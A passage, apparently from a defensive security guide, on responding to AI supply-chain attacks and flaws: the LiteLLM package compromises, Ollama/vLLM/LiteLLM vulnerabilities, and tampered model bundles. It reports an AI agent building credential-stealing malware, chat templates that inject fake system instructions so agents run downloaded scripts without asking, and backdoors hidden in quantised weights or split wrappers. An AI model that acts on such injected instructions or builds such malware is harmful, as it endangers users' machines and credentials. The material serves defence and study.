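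The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. According to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, the malicious container images were available on Docker Hub from 11:46 to 14:20 and on GitHub's registry until 13:51. The tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to the malicious image, so users who chose "stable" hoping for a safer version also received it.

TecnoAndroid reports that several security companies detected the attack within six minutes of publication. LiteLLM's staff learned of it only shortly before 13:00, which was 6 a.m. in California. They then had to wake the people who could remove images from the container registries, which is partly why the images stayed up for almost an hour longer than the package.

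Wiz, a cloud security company, estimated about 49,000 downloads from PyPI, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. The number of affected organisations could be much smaller, because a busy build system may download the same package dozens of times and security scanners also download it. But the estimate excludes the container images, and a single download to a company's mirror can supply hundreds of machines.

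Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen AWS keys to see which AI models the keys gave access to. Wiz connects this with "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models at the victim's expense. The malicious gateway first ran at the insurer at 01:35, so an attacker working at that speed would have been trying the insurer's keys by about 06:05, about seven and a half hours before the on-call engineer read the advisory at 13:40.

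### A valid signature on a malicious release

LiteLLM has signed its container images since version 1.83.0, the first release after the March attack. A careful user in October might have checked the signature and reasoned as follows:

1. The signature on this release matches LiteLLM's public key.
2. Only LiteLLM's release pipeline can produce a matching signature.
3. The pipeline signs only what it has built from LiteLLM's source repository.
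4. That repository contains only code that the maintainers accepted.
5. Therefore this release contains only code that the maintainers accepted.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first two premises seem to have been true, since the attacker got the signature by running the pipeline and didn't need to copy the key, though LiteLLM still replaced the key on 23 October. The third was false, because the pipeline was building from the lookalike repository. The fourth was true as far as anyone has found, at least for the source code labelled 1.107.0, but this didn't help once the pipeline had stopped using that code.

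Some of the confusion arises because "genuine" can mean either that a project's pipeline issued a release or that its maintainers meant to publish it. LiteLLM's version 1.107.0 was genuine only in the first sense, and a signature is good evidence of that. The same distinction applies to signed model files.

A user could try to repair the third premise by checking which repository the build came from. The build records for October's container image listed the repository as Berri-AI/litellm. A program that checked for an exact match with the correct name would have rejected the release, although a person could easily miss the hyphen. But with this repair, the argument depends entirely on the fourth premise, because an attacker with the owner's token could have put the malware into the real repository, and the build record would then have shown the correct name.

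Comparing the published package with the source code would have detected both attacks. In October, GMO Flatt Security found three files in the package that were absent from the source, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体*. Researchers at Endor Labs had found the same kind of mismatch in March, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. This check also works only if the repository is clean, and few operators will do it for every release.

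Signatures are still useful. In March the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded their files directly to PyPI. Fiedler and Larson note that Trusted Publishers lets users detect a release that did not come through a project's usual workflow. If LiteLLM had already been using it, a user who required evidence of that workflow could have rejected both March versions. The same check would not have stopped the October attack, which came through the usual workflow.

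### What LiteLLM changed after October

At the start of the investigation, the maintainers locked their public registries. Once they suspected that attackers controlled GitHub accounts, they removed every account from their GitHub organisation except one they were confident was safe. They also decided to treat every company token as stolen and revoke it, even if their tracing had not implicated it. That takes a lot of work, but it makes sense after an attack that began with a key somebody had marked for revocation but left working.

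On 15 November LiteLLM switched to keyless signing. The pipeline no longer stores a signing key. It authenticates to an outside service and receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes, so there is no lasting key to steal. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the check for the version of 4 December, in which the user names the exact workflow that must have signed the image. This strengthens the second premise of the argument, but that premise had not failed. The October attacker changed the release repository and ran the release from there, so the new check would probably have accepted 1.107.0 too. Preventing a repeat depends more on who can change that workflow and on how few credentials have owner rights.

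LiteLLM also announced changes to its release schedule on 2 November, and a trial of a version with long-term support. If these changes reduce the pressure for daily fixes, they remove the reason the team gave for relaxing its approval rule. LiteLLM also has a private registry, available since 12 November, which it uses to distribute fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before it publishes them.

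### Why uninstalling is not enough

The October package contained two startup hooks. One was a .pth file, like the one in March, that ran a program to steal credentials. The other was sitecustomize.py, which Python automatically imports at startup if it exists. It started a separate process that checked a reference on GitHub every hour, downloaded Python code from another server and ran it. The attacker could therefore change what infected machines did even after the release was gone from PyPI.

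Suppose an engineer at the insurer finds the release on the notebook server and runs `pip uninstall`. The command starts Python, so both hooks run before pip removes anything. The downloader may already be running as a separate process, and deleting the package's files does not stop it. Any code it has fetched could be anywhere on the disk. The next installation may also restore the package from pip's cache. The credentials have already been sent to the attacker, so uninstalling the package does not protect them.

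The March malware was similar. It installed a system service that requested new code from a server every 50 minutes, according to Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer*. When Sonatype's researchers requested the code, the server returned a link to a song. In Kubernetes clusters, the malware also tried to start highly privileged containers on every machine, so the infection could spread to servers that never had LiteLLM installed.

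### The operator's steps

These steps begin once responders have blocked the affected machine's network traffic and copied its memory and disk.

1. Do not start Python or pip. Responders can look for the malware with ordinary file commands, or examine a copy of the disk on another machine. After the October release the signs were a folder named litellm-1.107.0.dist-info and the files cook.pth, cook.py and sitecustomize.py. A sitecustomize.py alone is only a hint, because some companies have one of their own. LiteLLM also warned that finding none of the files does not clear a machine, as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports. Scheduled jobs and health checks written in Python can trigger the hooks too, so somebody has to suspend them. The advice of March was worse on this point. LiteLLM and several security companies told users to check their version with pip, which would have restarted the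 malware on any machine with 1.82.8.

2. Delete the startup files and kill the detached process. The files go first, because a Python program that starts in between would launch the process again. In October the process could be recognised by its lock file, remote_code_loader.lock in the temporary folder. After the March attack responders had to look for a service called sysmon and, in Kubernetes, for containers whose names began with "node-setup", as FutureSearch advised. The insurer can discard its three gateway containers once it has the copies. This step is mainly for machines that have to stay on for a while, such as the notebook server.

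3. Rebuild from a clean image. It is rarely possible to know everything that an attacker ran on a machine through a downloader, which is why Sonatype's researchers thought that rebuilding might be the safest course. The new build should take place on a machine where the release never ran, after somebody has emptied the package caches and removed the release from the local mirror. In October Wiz named 1.106.2 as the most recent safe version. (LiteLLM had audited its earlier releases after March.) The build file should pin digests as well as version numbers. Fiedler and Larson warn that the command pip freeze, which many teams use for pinning, records only the versions.

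The rebuild is also a good time to add a delay before installing new releases. Fiedler and Larson recommend setting the installer to ignore any release less than, say, three days old, which would have kept out both the March and October versions. GMO Flatt Security, which sells a service with a three-day hold, reported no harm to its users in October. Malware could still be discovered in time if everyone waited, because the companies that found the October release within minutes did not have to wait for victims to complain. However, the delay also holds back urgent fixes, so the insurer needs a way to make exceptions for those.

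4. Rotate every credential the release could reach. For the insurer that means the gateway's database password and provider key, and the build system's three credentials for fetching packages, publishing images and changing production. That makes five before anyone has looked at the notebook server, where the October malware would also have searched for SSH keys, saved browser logins and the login files of AI coding tools. Changing a password does not always end sessions that are already open, so users should sign out everywhere. Some keys are easy to overlook. The October malware tried to read the providers' keys from the gateway's own database, so searching only files and environment variables would miss them.

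All the old credentials should stop working before any new ones come into use. Suppose that at 14:30 the security lead sets a new database password and stores it where the build system can read it, but doesn't revoke the build system's old production key until 17:30. For three hours, the attacker can use that key to fetch the new password. Aqua described the same weakness in its own rotation in March. Revoking everything first takes the service down, but this disrupts the insurer little because the claims handlers are already working by hand. A company that cannot tolerate the outage should start with the credentials that can read other secrets. Someone should also be responsible for the list. Testing that each old credential fails would have caught LiteLLM's master key in May.

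5. Hunt for use of the stolen credentials. The search covers the whole exposure window. Useful signs in cloud logs are requests from unfamiliar addresses that ask who a key belongs to or which AI models it can use, and bills for models nobody ordered. In the database, responders look for unusually large reads. In the code repositories they look for new branches that alter the build, which is how the October attacker collected LiteLLM's secrets, and for missing build records. LiteLLM's first account of the attack said that the intruder had deleted some of those. Responders also need to find whatever the attacker created, because a database user made with the stolen password keeps working after the password changes. For the same reason the hunt should continue for some weeks after the rotation.

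## Vulnerable inference libraries when nobody knows whether they were exploited

Running a flawed but genuine release, unlike running a malicious one, does not mean that an attacker's code ran on the operator's machines. For months, anyone who knew of the flaw could have exploited it, but perhaps nobody did. The operator therefore has to decide whether to just patch the flaw or also respond as if an attacker had got in.

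### Three flaws with different worst cases

Ollama is a popular program for running models on one's own machines. Versions before 0.17.1 have a flaw, numbered CVE-2026-7482, that lets a stranger obtain part of the server's working memory without logging in. According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from the security company that found it, the memory can contain prompts, other users' conversations and environment variables, which often include passwords and API keys. Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are open to the internet. (The attacker sends the server a malformed model file, so this is not one of the flaws that an operator triggers by loading a malicious model.)

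The attacker can read memory through this flaw but can't change anything. MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the official record, rates the effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity as none. In the worst case, the attacker therefore steals secrets and uses them to access other systems. Memory holds recent conversations rather than a month's archive, but an attacker can repeat the theft as often as they like. If the memory also held the password to the insurer's log database, the attacker could read all 3.6 million stored pairs.

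CVE-2026-22778 is a flaw in how the vLLM engine handles images and video. Someone who can submit media to a vulnerable server may be able to run their own code on it. The flaw can't be exploited if the engine serves a text-only model, because it doesn't decode media. Otherwise, the worst case is much broader than with Ollama, since the attacker could read every prompt, rewrite answers, replace the weights on disk and try to reach other machines. Upgrading vLLM wouldn't undo any of this, so the operator would have to rebuild the server and compare the digests of its weights with the originals.

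The third flaw, CVE-2026-42271, is in the LiteLLM gateway. It affects versions from 1.74.2 up to but not including 1.83.7, and lets any user with a login run commands on the gateway's machine, according to The Hacker News (2026). Microsoft (2026) points to public research that combines it with a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses, so that in some configurations the attacker needs no login. On 8 June 2026, CISA added the LiteLLM flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The worst case resembles vLLM's, but the attacker also gets the gateway's credentials. Voice&Data's *AI infrastructure opens new gateways to cloud compromise* reports that the security company TrendAI found more than 23,000 LiteLLM gateways open to the internet.

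Severity scores don't reflect these differences. The Ollama leak has a published score of 9.1 out of 10 and the LiteLLM flaw 8.7, yet only the LiteLLM flaw lets the attacker take over the gateway. A response team should start from what the attacker could have read or changed.

### The 69 days before the Ollama disclosure

Ollama released the fix on 25 February 2026, but the release notes did not identify it as a security update, according to NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*. Cyera published its advisory on 5 May, 69 days later. The disclosure date is slightly uncertain because MITRE's record appeared on 4 May, while Cyera's timeline puts publication on 1 and 2 May. That timeline also has an entry for 29 February 2026, which is not a valid date, so MITRE's record is probably more reliable.

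The delay occurred even though Cyera had warned Ollama's maintainers on 26 February that users would not know to update quickly if the release didn't mention security. Ollama had asked the researchers to obtain a CVE number themselves. They applied to MITRE on 2 March, still had no resolution on 26 April, and turned to another organisation that could assign one.

Fixing a flaw quietly can give users time to upgrade before attackers learn of it, but only if users do upgrade and attackers don't read the fix. Ollama's source code is public, and the change was titled "ensure tensor size is valid". Microsoft's Red Team argues that every patch is also a disclosure, and that AI is making it faster to find the flaw from the patch. For 69 days, attackers could study the fix while most users had no reason to think it urgent.

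The one public hint was a report of a similar flaw in the same part of Ollama, which NewMaxx notes the coordination centre CERT/CC published on 22 April. Jeremy Brown had found that flaw with the help of AI. Nobody has established publicly whether it is the same bug, but if two parties found such similar flaws within months, a third could have found one before February. An operator should therefore search at least the 69 days. The full period runs from the day the vulnerable server first became reachable to the day somebody upgraded it.

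Suppose a data scientist at the insurer had been running an old version of Ollama on the notebook server, where anyone on the office network could reach it. On 5 May, the insurer's 30-day database goes back only to 5 April, so 39 of the 69 days are missing. The database also holds only prompts and answers that passed through the gateway, so it would not include requests sent straight to Ollama. The office firewall's record of outgoing connections would be more useful, because the attacker has to send the stolen memory somewhere, but suppose the insurer keeps that for 30 days too.

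US federal agencies now have a stricter standard. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) requires them to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The memorandum is dated 22 May, too late for this case, but a year of logs would have covered the 69 days and left room for slow upgrades. The median time to fully fix flaws in CISA's catalogue was 43 days, according to Verizon figures cited in Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). An operator who took that long to upgrade after 5 May would need 112 days of logs.

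### "There is no evidence of exploitation"

After a disclosure like this, managers often hear that there is no evidence of exploitation, and conclude that nothing was exposed. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Anyone who exploited the flaw would have left a trace.
2. A log recorded the trace.
3. The log still existed when responders searched it.
4. The attacker had not altered the log.
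5. Responders would have recognised the trace, and they found none.

If all five are true, nobody exploited the flaw. But the person reporting "no evidence" has often checked only that a search came back empty.

"No evidence" can also mean that nobody has reported exploitation anywhere in the world, which is a weaker claim. CISA's rating in the Ollama record lists exploitation as "none", but the rating is time-stamped 70 minutes after the record was published, so it could hardly have accounted for later attacks. On 10 May, NewMaxx still knew of no confirmed victims. Attackers were already probing exposed AI servers before the fix existed, though this doesn't show that anyone used the Ollama flaw. The security company GreyNoise recorded 91,000 attack sessions on decoy AI systems between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking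 misconfigured proxies*. In one campaign, the attackers abused features such as model downloads to make servers connect to a machine they controlled.

The first two premises are doubtful for Ollama. NewMaxx notes that the server neither crashes nor logs an error during the attack. The traces are ordinary requests to create a model and send it to another server, and an operator will have a record of them only if a proxy or firewall in front of Ollama logged them. The third premise fails for 39 of the 69 days on the insurer's notebook server.

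The fourth premise is stronger for Ollama than for the other two, since a flaw that only reads memory gives an attacker no way to edit a log. An attacker who runs commands on the insurer's gateway can write to the log database and, unless the gateway's account is restricted to adding records, delete records of the attack. The remedy is to send a copy of each log to a separate system that the gateway can't alter. Vought's memorandum makes regular hashing of logs part of its third maturity level. The hashes must also be stored where the attacker can't alter them, and they can't restore deleted records.

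Responders usually search for published signs of an attack, such as addresses and file names, but none had been published for the Ollama flaw when NewMaxx wrote. Sending a model to an unfamiliar destination would be suspicious, but responders would notice only if they knew to check for it.

A search that finds nothing still lowers the estimated chance of exploitation, and the reduction can be calculated. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody exploited the notebook server. Its firewall records cover 30 of the 69 days, and a search would recognise four out of five intrusions on those days. If an intrusion was equally likely on any day, the search would have about a 35 per cent chance of catching it. Finding nothing then lowers the estimate to 0.2 × 0.65 / (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8), or 14 per cent. With records for all 69 days, the estimate would fall to just under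 5 per cent. The starting figure is a guess, but the comparison shows how much the reduction depends on having old logs.

### What intruders did inside AI gateways and related systems

In August 2026, Microsoft described intrusions into three kinds of AI system: a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow server (which finds documents for a model to use) and a Kestra server (which runs automated workflows). Microsoft had high confidence that the intruders probably got into the gateway through its exposed interface, in a way consistent with CVE-2026-42271 and the Starlette flaw.

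Once inside the gateway, the intruders read the environment variables of its main process and collected provider keys, the gateway's master key, passwords, and the address and login for its database. Their program tried three tools for sending the data out, in case one was missing or blocked. They then used the stolen login to open the database and copy the tables holding model settings and the keys the gateway had issued to its users. Rotating only the keys in the environment would therefore not have been enough.

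The intruders also prepared the machine for mining cryptocurrency and removed rival miners' scheduled jobs. To keep their access, they added their own SSH key to a service account, set programs to restart automatically, and gave some files an attribute that prevents ordinary deletion. Upgrading LiteLLM would have closed their original way in, but it would not have undone these changes.

On the RAGFlow server, the attackers changed the application's start-up code to capture each provider key when someone configured it. If an administrator had responded by entering a new key in the same application, the attackers would have received that one too.

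The intruders on the Kestra server could read the environment variables of other containers on that machine. They later ran a collection script without first saving it as a file, and stored its output in Kestra's database. A search for suspicious files would have missed that step.

Even with detailed monitoring data, Microsoft had low confidence about which flaw, if any, let the intruders run code on the RAGFlow server, and some of the recorded commands were cut short. The three cases are better evidence of what attackers do after entry than of how often they get in. They give no rate of exploitation, and Microsoft could describe them because its monitoring had recorded them. An intrusion on an unmonitored server would probably never appear in such a report.

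### When to presume a breach

Published advice differs on how much evidence an operator needs before treating a flaw as a breach. Cyera tells operators to assume that secrets in memory may have leaked if their Ollama server was accessible from the internet. Microsoft likewise recommends rotating credentials for any gateway that was exposed or compromised. After finding two other flaws in LiteLLM, Check Point Research instead advised rotating provider keys if there was any indication of unauthorised access, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*. Check Point's rule saves work where good logs exist, but an operator without them may find no sign of access only because there are no records to check.

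The US government's rule depends on whether attackers are known to be using the flaw. Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, sets deadlines for federal agencies based on whether the system is open to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue of exploited flaws, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether it gives total or only partial control. In Tenable's reading, if the flaw is in the catalogue and gives total control, an agency must patch within three days and also check for signs of compromise (forensic triage). The three-day deadline also applies, without the triage, to a flaw that is not in the catalogue if the system is open to the internet and an attacker can automate the attack and gain total control.

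The Ollama flaw would have fallen into that gap in early May. CISA had rated it automatable, with total impact, but had not listed it as exploited. (The rating scheme counts total disclosure of information as total impact, so a memory leak can qualify.) An agency with an exposed server would have had to patch quickly but not to check whether anyone had already exploited the flaw. The catalogue depends on somebody noticing attacks, so it is less likely to include flaws that leave few traces, even though those are the flaws for which operators most need to check for past exploitation.

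It makes sense to limit triage, though, because any large organisation has thousands of flaws, and a team that investigated each as a breach would never finish. Tenable reports that in CISA's initial analysis of one large agency, only 1 per cent of cases needed action within three days. IANS's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) says the directive is vague about what forensic triage involves, but that it will probably mean searching logs for published signs of attack. Such a search would achieve little for a flaw with no published signs.

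Rotating a few credentials is much cheaper than a full investigation, so it should need less evidence. Suppose the notebook server's environment contains the database password, which would cost the insurer $2,000 in staff time to replace. Theft of the database would cost $2 million, and an intruder who obtained the password would have a one in ten chance of using it to steal the database. Rotation is worth its cost whenever the chance of exploitation is above 1 per cent. If the starting estimate is 20 per cent, a clean search could lower it to 1 per cent only if the search would have caught about 96 per cent of intrusions. The insurer should therefore rotate the password without waiting for the search. The search still matters for more expensive decisions, such as whether to treat the stored conversations as stolen.

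A reasonable rule is to presume a breach of whatever the flaw exposes if anyone the operator wouldn't trust with it could have reached the flaw. The exception is when complete logs, stored outside the attacker's control, show that nobody exploited the flaw. A login requirement reduces the number of people who could have reached it, but only if attackers can't bypass the login. The presumption applies even when no exploitation is known. Known exploitation makes the response more urgent and justifies stronger measures, such as rebuilding machines rather than only replacing secrets.

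A patch is enough if no untrusted party could have reached the flaw at any point in the period. Evidence of this is usually firmer than an empty log search, but it has to come from the operator's own configuration history, because current firewall rules don't show what was open earlier. Sources disagree even about Ollama's default, which Cyera describes as listening on all network interfaces and MITRE's record describes as listening only to the local machine. NewMaxx also warns of container settings that open the port to a network, and of tunnels set up for a demonstration and never closed.

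The table applies the rule to the insurer, assuming its engine is vLLM, its gateway is an affected version of LiteLLM, and a colleague of the data scientist has Ollama on a laptop.

| Component | Reachable by whom | Authentication | Known exploitation | Log coverage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM engine | Nobody, since the model accepts only text | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Configuration history is enough | Patch |
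| Ollama on a laptop, local access only | Programs on the laptop | None | None confirmed by 10 May | None | Patch, unless the laptop has other signs of intrusion |
| Ollama on the notebook server | Anyone on the office network | None | None confirmed by 10 May | 30 of 69 days | Patch, rotate every secret the server held, treat its prompts as possibly read |
| LiteLLM gateway, office network only | Anyone on the office network | Required, but attackers may be able to bypass it | Yes | 30 days, in a database the gateway can alter | Preserve evidence, rebuild, rotate every credential the gateway could reach |
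| LiteLLM gateway, open to the internet | Anyone | Required, but attackers may be able to bypass it | Yes | 30 days, in a database the gateway can alter | As above, treat the stored conversations as read, and search neighbouring machines for the attacker |

The gateway on the office network is the most debatable case. An intruder would have needed a foothold in the office first, and the LiteLLM intrusion that Microsoft described began at an exposed gateway. But a full response takes little more work than a patch here, because the insurer's gateway runs in containers that the upgrade replaces anyway. The insurer would also have to copy the containers' memory and disks first and rotate the database password and the provider key. CISA's guidance for urgent cases also calls for collecting evidence before patching, with a written report within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington's blog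 Inside Privacy. If the copies show that the gateway process started a command shell, which routing requests to models doesn't normally require, the insurer should move to the response in the last row.

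## Tampered model weights and the files that travel with them

A fully patched engine can still load a bad model. A tampered model bundle is one that someone has changed or replaced since its maker released it, whether in the registry, during the download or on the operator's own disk. A bundle is malicious from the start if its maker built it to do harm. Comparing the files with the maker's release exposes tampering, but it won't expose a bundle that was malicious from the start, because the files will match.

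"Maker" has to mean the party the operator intended to get the model from, so responders need to identify that party before they compare files. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text. An account called Open-OSS then published a fake with the same name on Hugging Face, according to The Hacker News (2026). The fake copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing malware. Checking the downloaded files against OpenAI's page would have exposed the script, but a user who checked them against Open-OSS's own page would have found no difference.

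The harmful part of a bundle can be code that runs when the model loads, configuration that changes the model's inputs or outputs, or the weights themselves.

### Code that runs when a model loads

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions that Python executes as it opens the file. According to the security company ReversingLabs, Hugging Face checks these files with Picklescan, a scanner that looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. In early 2025, ReversingLabs found two malicious models that the scanner had not flagged. The attackers had deliberately broken the files partway through. Python executes the instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before it reached the break, but the scanner only reported an error. The models had apparently been online for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found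 on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). Hugging Face has since improved how the scanner handles broken files.

A bundle can also carry ordinary Python files and a configuration file that tells the loading software to use them. Hugging Face's loading library, transformers, runs such files only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model that worked this way, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Anyone who loaded it with the setting on ran a credential stealer before the library had read any weights. An AI agent had built the bundle and published its own keys when it tested the malware on its own machine.

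Five hours later the same account uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. A scanner that looks for malicious weight files would have nothing to examine. The malware sent stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face itself, so a firewall that allowed all traffic to the registry would have let the data out. ThreatRoundup advises operators to let their servers download from the registry but not write to it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

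The fake Privacy Filter relied more on its victims, because its instructions told them to run the script themselves. The script then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. This let the attackers switch malware without changing any file in the repository, so two people with identical downloads could have received different programs. An investigator therefore cannot use a digest of the bundle to determine which program ran. The malware also removed the scheduled task that had launched it, so a later search of the machine might find little.

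The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, the security company that identified it on 7 May, thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these figures, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The number of victims is therefore unknown, and a high download count is poor evidence that a model is genuine. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run a file from the repository to treat the machine as fully compromised and not to log in to anything from it before wiping it. Users also need to end their browser sessions, because a stolen session cookie can let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication. Six more repositories had a similar script, and a search for "Privacy Filter" alone would have missed them.

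### When the loader ignores the setting

Code from a malicious bundle may have run even if trust_remote_code was off, because not every version of the loading software enforces the setting. In 2026, researchers found several versions that did not.

One of them was the vLLM engine. From version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0, two of its files for particular model types always switched the setting on when they loaded parts of a model, even if the user had refused remote code. The US vulnerability database, NVD, lists this flaw as CVE-2026-27893. If the insurer ran vLLM 0.17 with the setting off, the engineer would still have to check whether the insurer's model used either file.

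The security company Zafran found related flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another. Anything that made the two steps read different data could bypass the check. In one case, the library accidentally looked for a file named None.py, which the check did not cover. In another, the library skipped the check when the user loaded a model from a local folder, so downloading a bundle first and opening it later gave no protection. Hugging Face fixed these flaws in version 0.38.0 on 1 May.

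The flaw that matters most to investigators, CVE-2026-45804, depended on timing. The library made two requests to the registry, checked the configuration it received from the first, and loaded the model after the second. If somebody changed the configuration between the two requests, the library ran code it had never checked. The gap was about 0.3 seconds, and only a first download was at risk, because the library used a saved copy after that. Zafran nevertheless pointed out that an attacker could briefly change a popular repository, change it back, and expect to compromise at least one user.

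If ten people a minute download a model for the first time, on average 0.05 of them are inside the gap at any moment, so the attacker would have to make the change about 20 times to catch one person. After each reversal, the current files match the maker's release again, and a scan of the repository finds nothing. The victim's disk may still hold the malicious code, but if the download happened on a short-lived build machine, the repository's revision history may be the only evidence left. Twenty changes and reversals would stand out in that history, but the repository's owner, or someone with the owner's credentials, can rewrite or delete it, so responders should save a copy early.

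Pinning the download to one revision would have closed the timing gap, because both requests would have returned the same configuration. It would not have helped if that revision already contained a file called None.py.

### Chat templates and other configuration

Configuration can alter a model's answers without changing its weights. An altered tokenizer changes the model's input, and an altered chat template can add text to every conversation. A wrapper, a script that builds the model's prompt or edits its answer, can do either. The chat template is a small program written in the Jinja language, but loading software normally runs it in a sandbox that only lets it produce text.

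*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones. All five used GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, which packs the weights, chat template and other settings into a single file.

An account called Mir2k had published two of the five and advertised them as "uncensored" models. Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights. Engines such as llama.cpp and Ollama never read that part of the file, so the models worked normally and the program did nothing. On 26 November, Mir2k changed the chat templates so that every answer began with a command that would extract and start the program. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam.

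Accounts differ on whether using the model was enough to infect a computer. Head Topics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* (2026) suggests that the malware ran once an application loaded the new template. But iXBT's *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains that the user had to run the command the model displayed, which fits what a template can do. The insurer's assistant would have displayed a strange line above each answer, but this would have harmed nobody unless a handler pasted the line into a terminal.

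The other three repositories, from the account timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands. When a message contained a phrase such as "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. An agent might do so without asking anyone. Nobody recovered the script, so its effects are unknown.

The Mir2k case also makes it harder to separate tampered bundles from malicious ones. Mir2k both made and changed the files, so the later version was different but not tampered with. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, describes the early files as entirely clean, but Faisal and Head Topics both report that the Windows program was there from the first upload, without a way to start. Faisal has the two models appearing on 22 and 24 November, while Head Topics has 14 and 16 November. An operator checking its records should search from 14 November, the earliest reported date,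 and should not clear a copy merely because it predates the template change.

Taking the models down from Hugging Face didn't remove copies elsewhere. Downloads rose from 2,428 at the time of the report to 2,807 before the takedown, and on 28 November a copy of one timdedid model was still available in Ollama's public library.

Five in 3.27 million is about one repository in 650,000. That rate is only partly reassuring, because the tool that Düzgün released looks for programs attached to GGUF files and for suspicious templates, and does not test what the weights do. Hugging Face had also removed the 13 repositories of the JFrog case two days before the scan. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, which scans models in partnership with Hugging Face, has flagged far more, about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. Most of the difference probably comes from what each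 scan counts, since a model file can contain a risky function without anyone having meant harm.

Reading the template on the model's web page is a weak check. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template while the file contains a malicious one, so responders need to extract the template from the file they ran. Moving to safetensors, a format that stores only numbers, leaves no room for an attached program but doesn't protect the template, which then sits in a separate file that an attacker can change just as easily.

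### Intact weights with an altered wrapper

An attacker can split a harmful change between two files so that neither looks suspicious alone. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) demonstrated this in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* with a normal model that came with an altered wrapper and an altered metadata file.

The wrapper W contains an innocent-looking piece of text, the marker. The attacker also has a secret key k, and computes two values to put in the metadata file:

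- a = HMAC_k(marker), a keyed digest that only someone with k can compute
- h = SHA-256(N(W)), a digest of the whole wrapper after a function N has removed comments and tidied the spacing

Each time the application runs, the wrapper recomputes both values and compares them with the stored ones. If both match, the wrapper changes the model's answer, for example by adding text at the beginning. Otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged. The values that activate the wrapper are stored in the metadata, where they look like two meaningless strings of characters, so someone who reads only the wrapper doesn't see them.

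The second comparison makes the attack hard to investigate. If an engineer at the insurer suspects the wrapper and adds a line to print what it is doing, the wrapper's digest changes, the comparison fails, and the assistant behaves correctly until she removes the line. To catch the attack, she would have to observe the original file from outside, with the original metadata and settings in place.

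Arif and colleagues ran the attack on fifteen language and vision-language models, but this adds less support than it seems to, because the wrapper edits the answer after the model has finished and would work much the same with any model. A stronger objection is that the attack needs a key that the attacker leaves out of the published files. Somebody has to supply it on the victim's system, for instance as an environment variable, yet Arif and colleagues assume that the attacker can't run arbitrary code there. A dishonest contractor who sets up the application could supply the key, but a stranger who uploads a bundle to a registry would struggle to.

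The split hides the attack from people who inspect one file at a time. But the altered wrapper and metadata both have different digests from the originals, so an operator who compares every file with the maker's release would find them at once. Comparing only the weights would miss both.

### The weights themselves

An operator can detect altered weights by checking their digest, but not by scanning the file, because altered weights are still just numbers and look like any others. Detecting hidden behaviour by testing the model is a separate and harder problem.

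Comparing digests is harder when the operator did not download the maker's own file. Many people use quantised copies, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Volunteers often make these copies, and a copy's digest necessarily differs from the original's. The operator can check that the file is the one the volunteer published, but not that it faithfully represents the maker's model.

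Quantisation can also hide an attack. *Mind the Gap*, a paper on the GGUF format, describes how an attacker can use the small rounding errors from quantisation to train a model that misbehaves once quantised but appears harmless at full precision. On three popular models, the difference between the two versions was 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content of the attacker's choice, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. Testing only the full-precision model can therefore miss misbehaviour in the quantised version that an operator runs. Making one's own quantised copy helps against tampering by a volunteer who publishes quantised copies, but not if the model's maker trained the attack into the full-precision weights.

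### Signing a whole bundle

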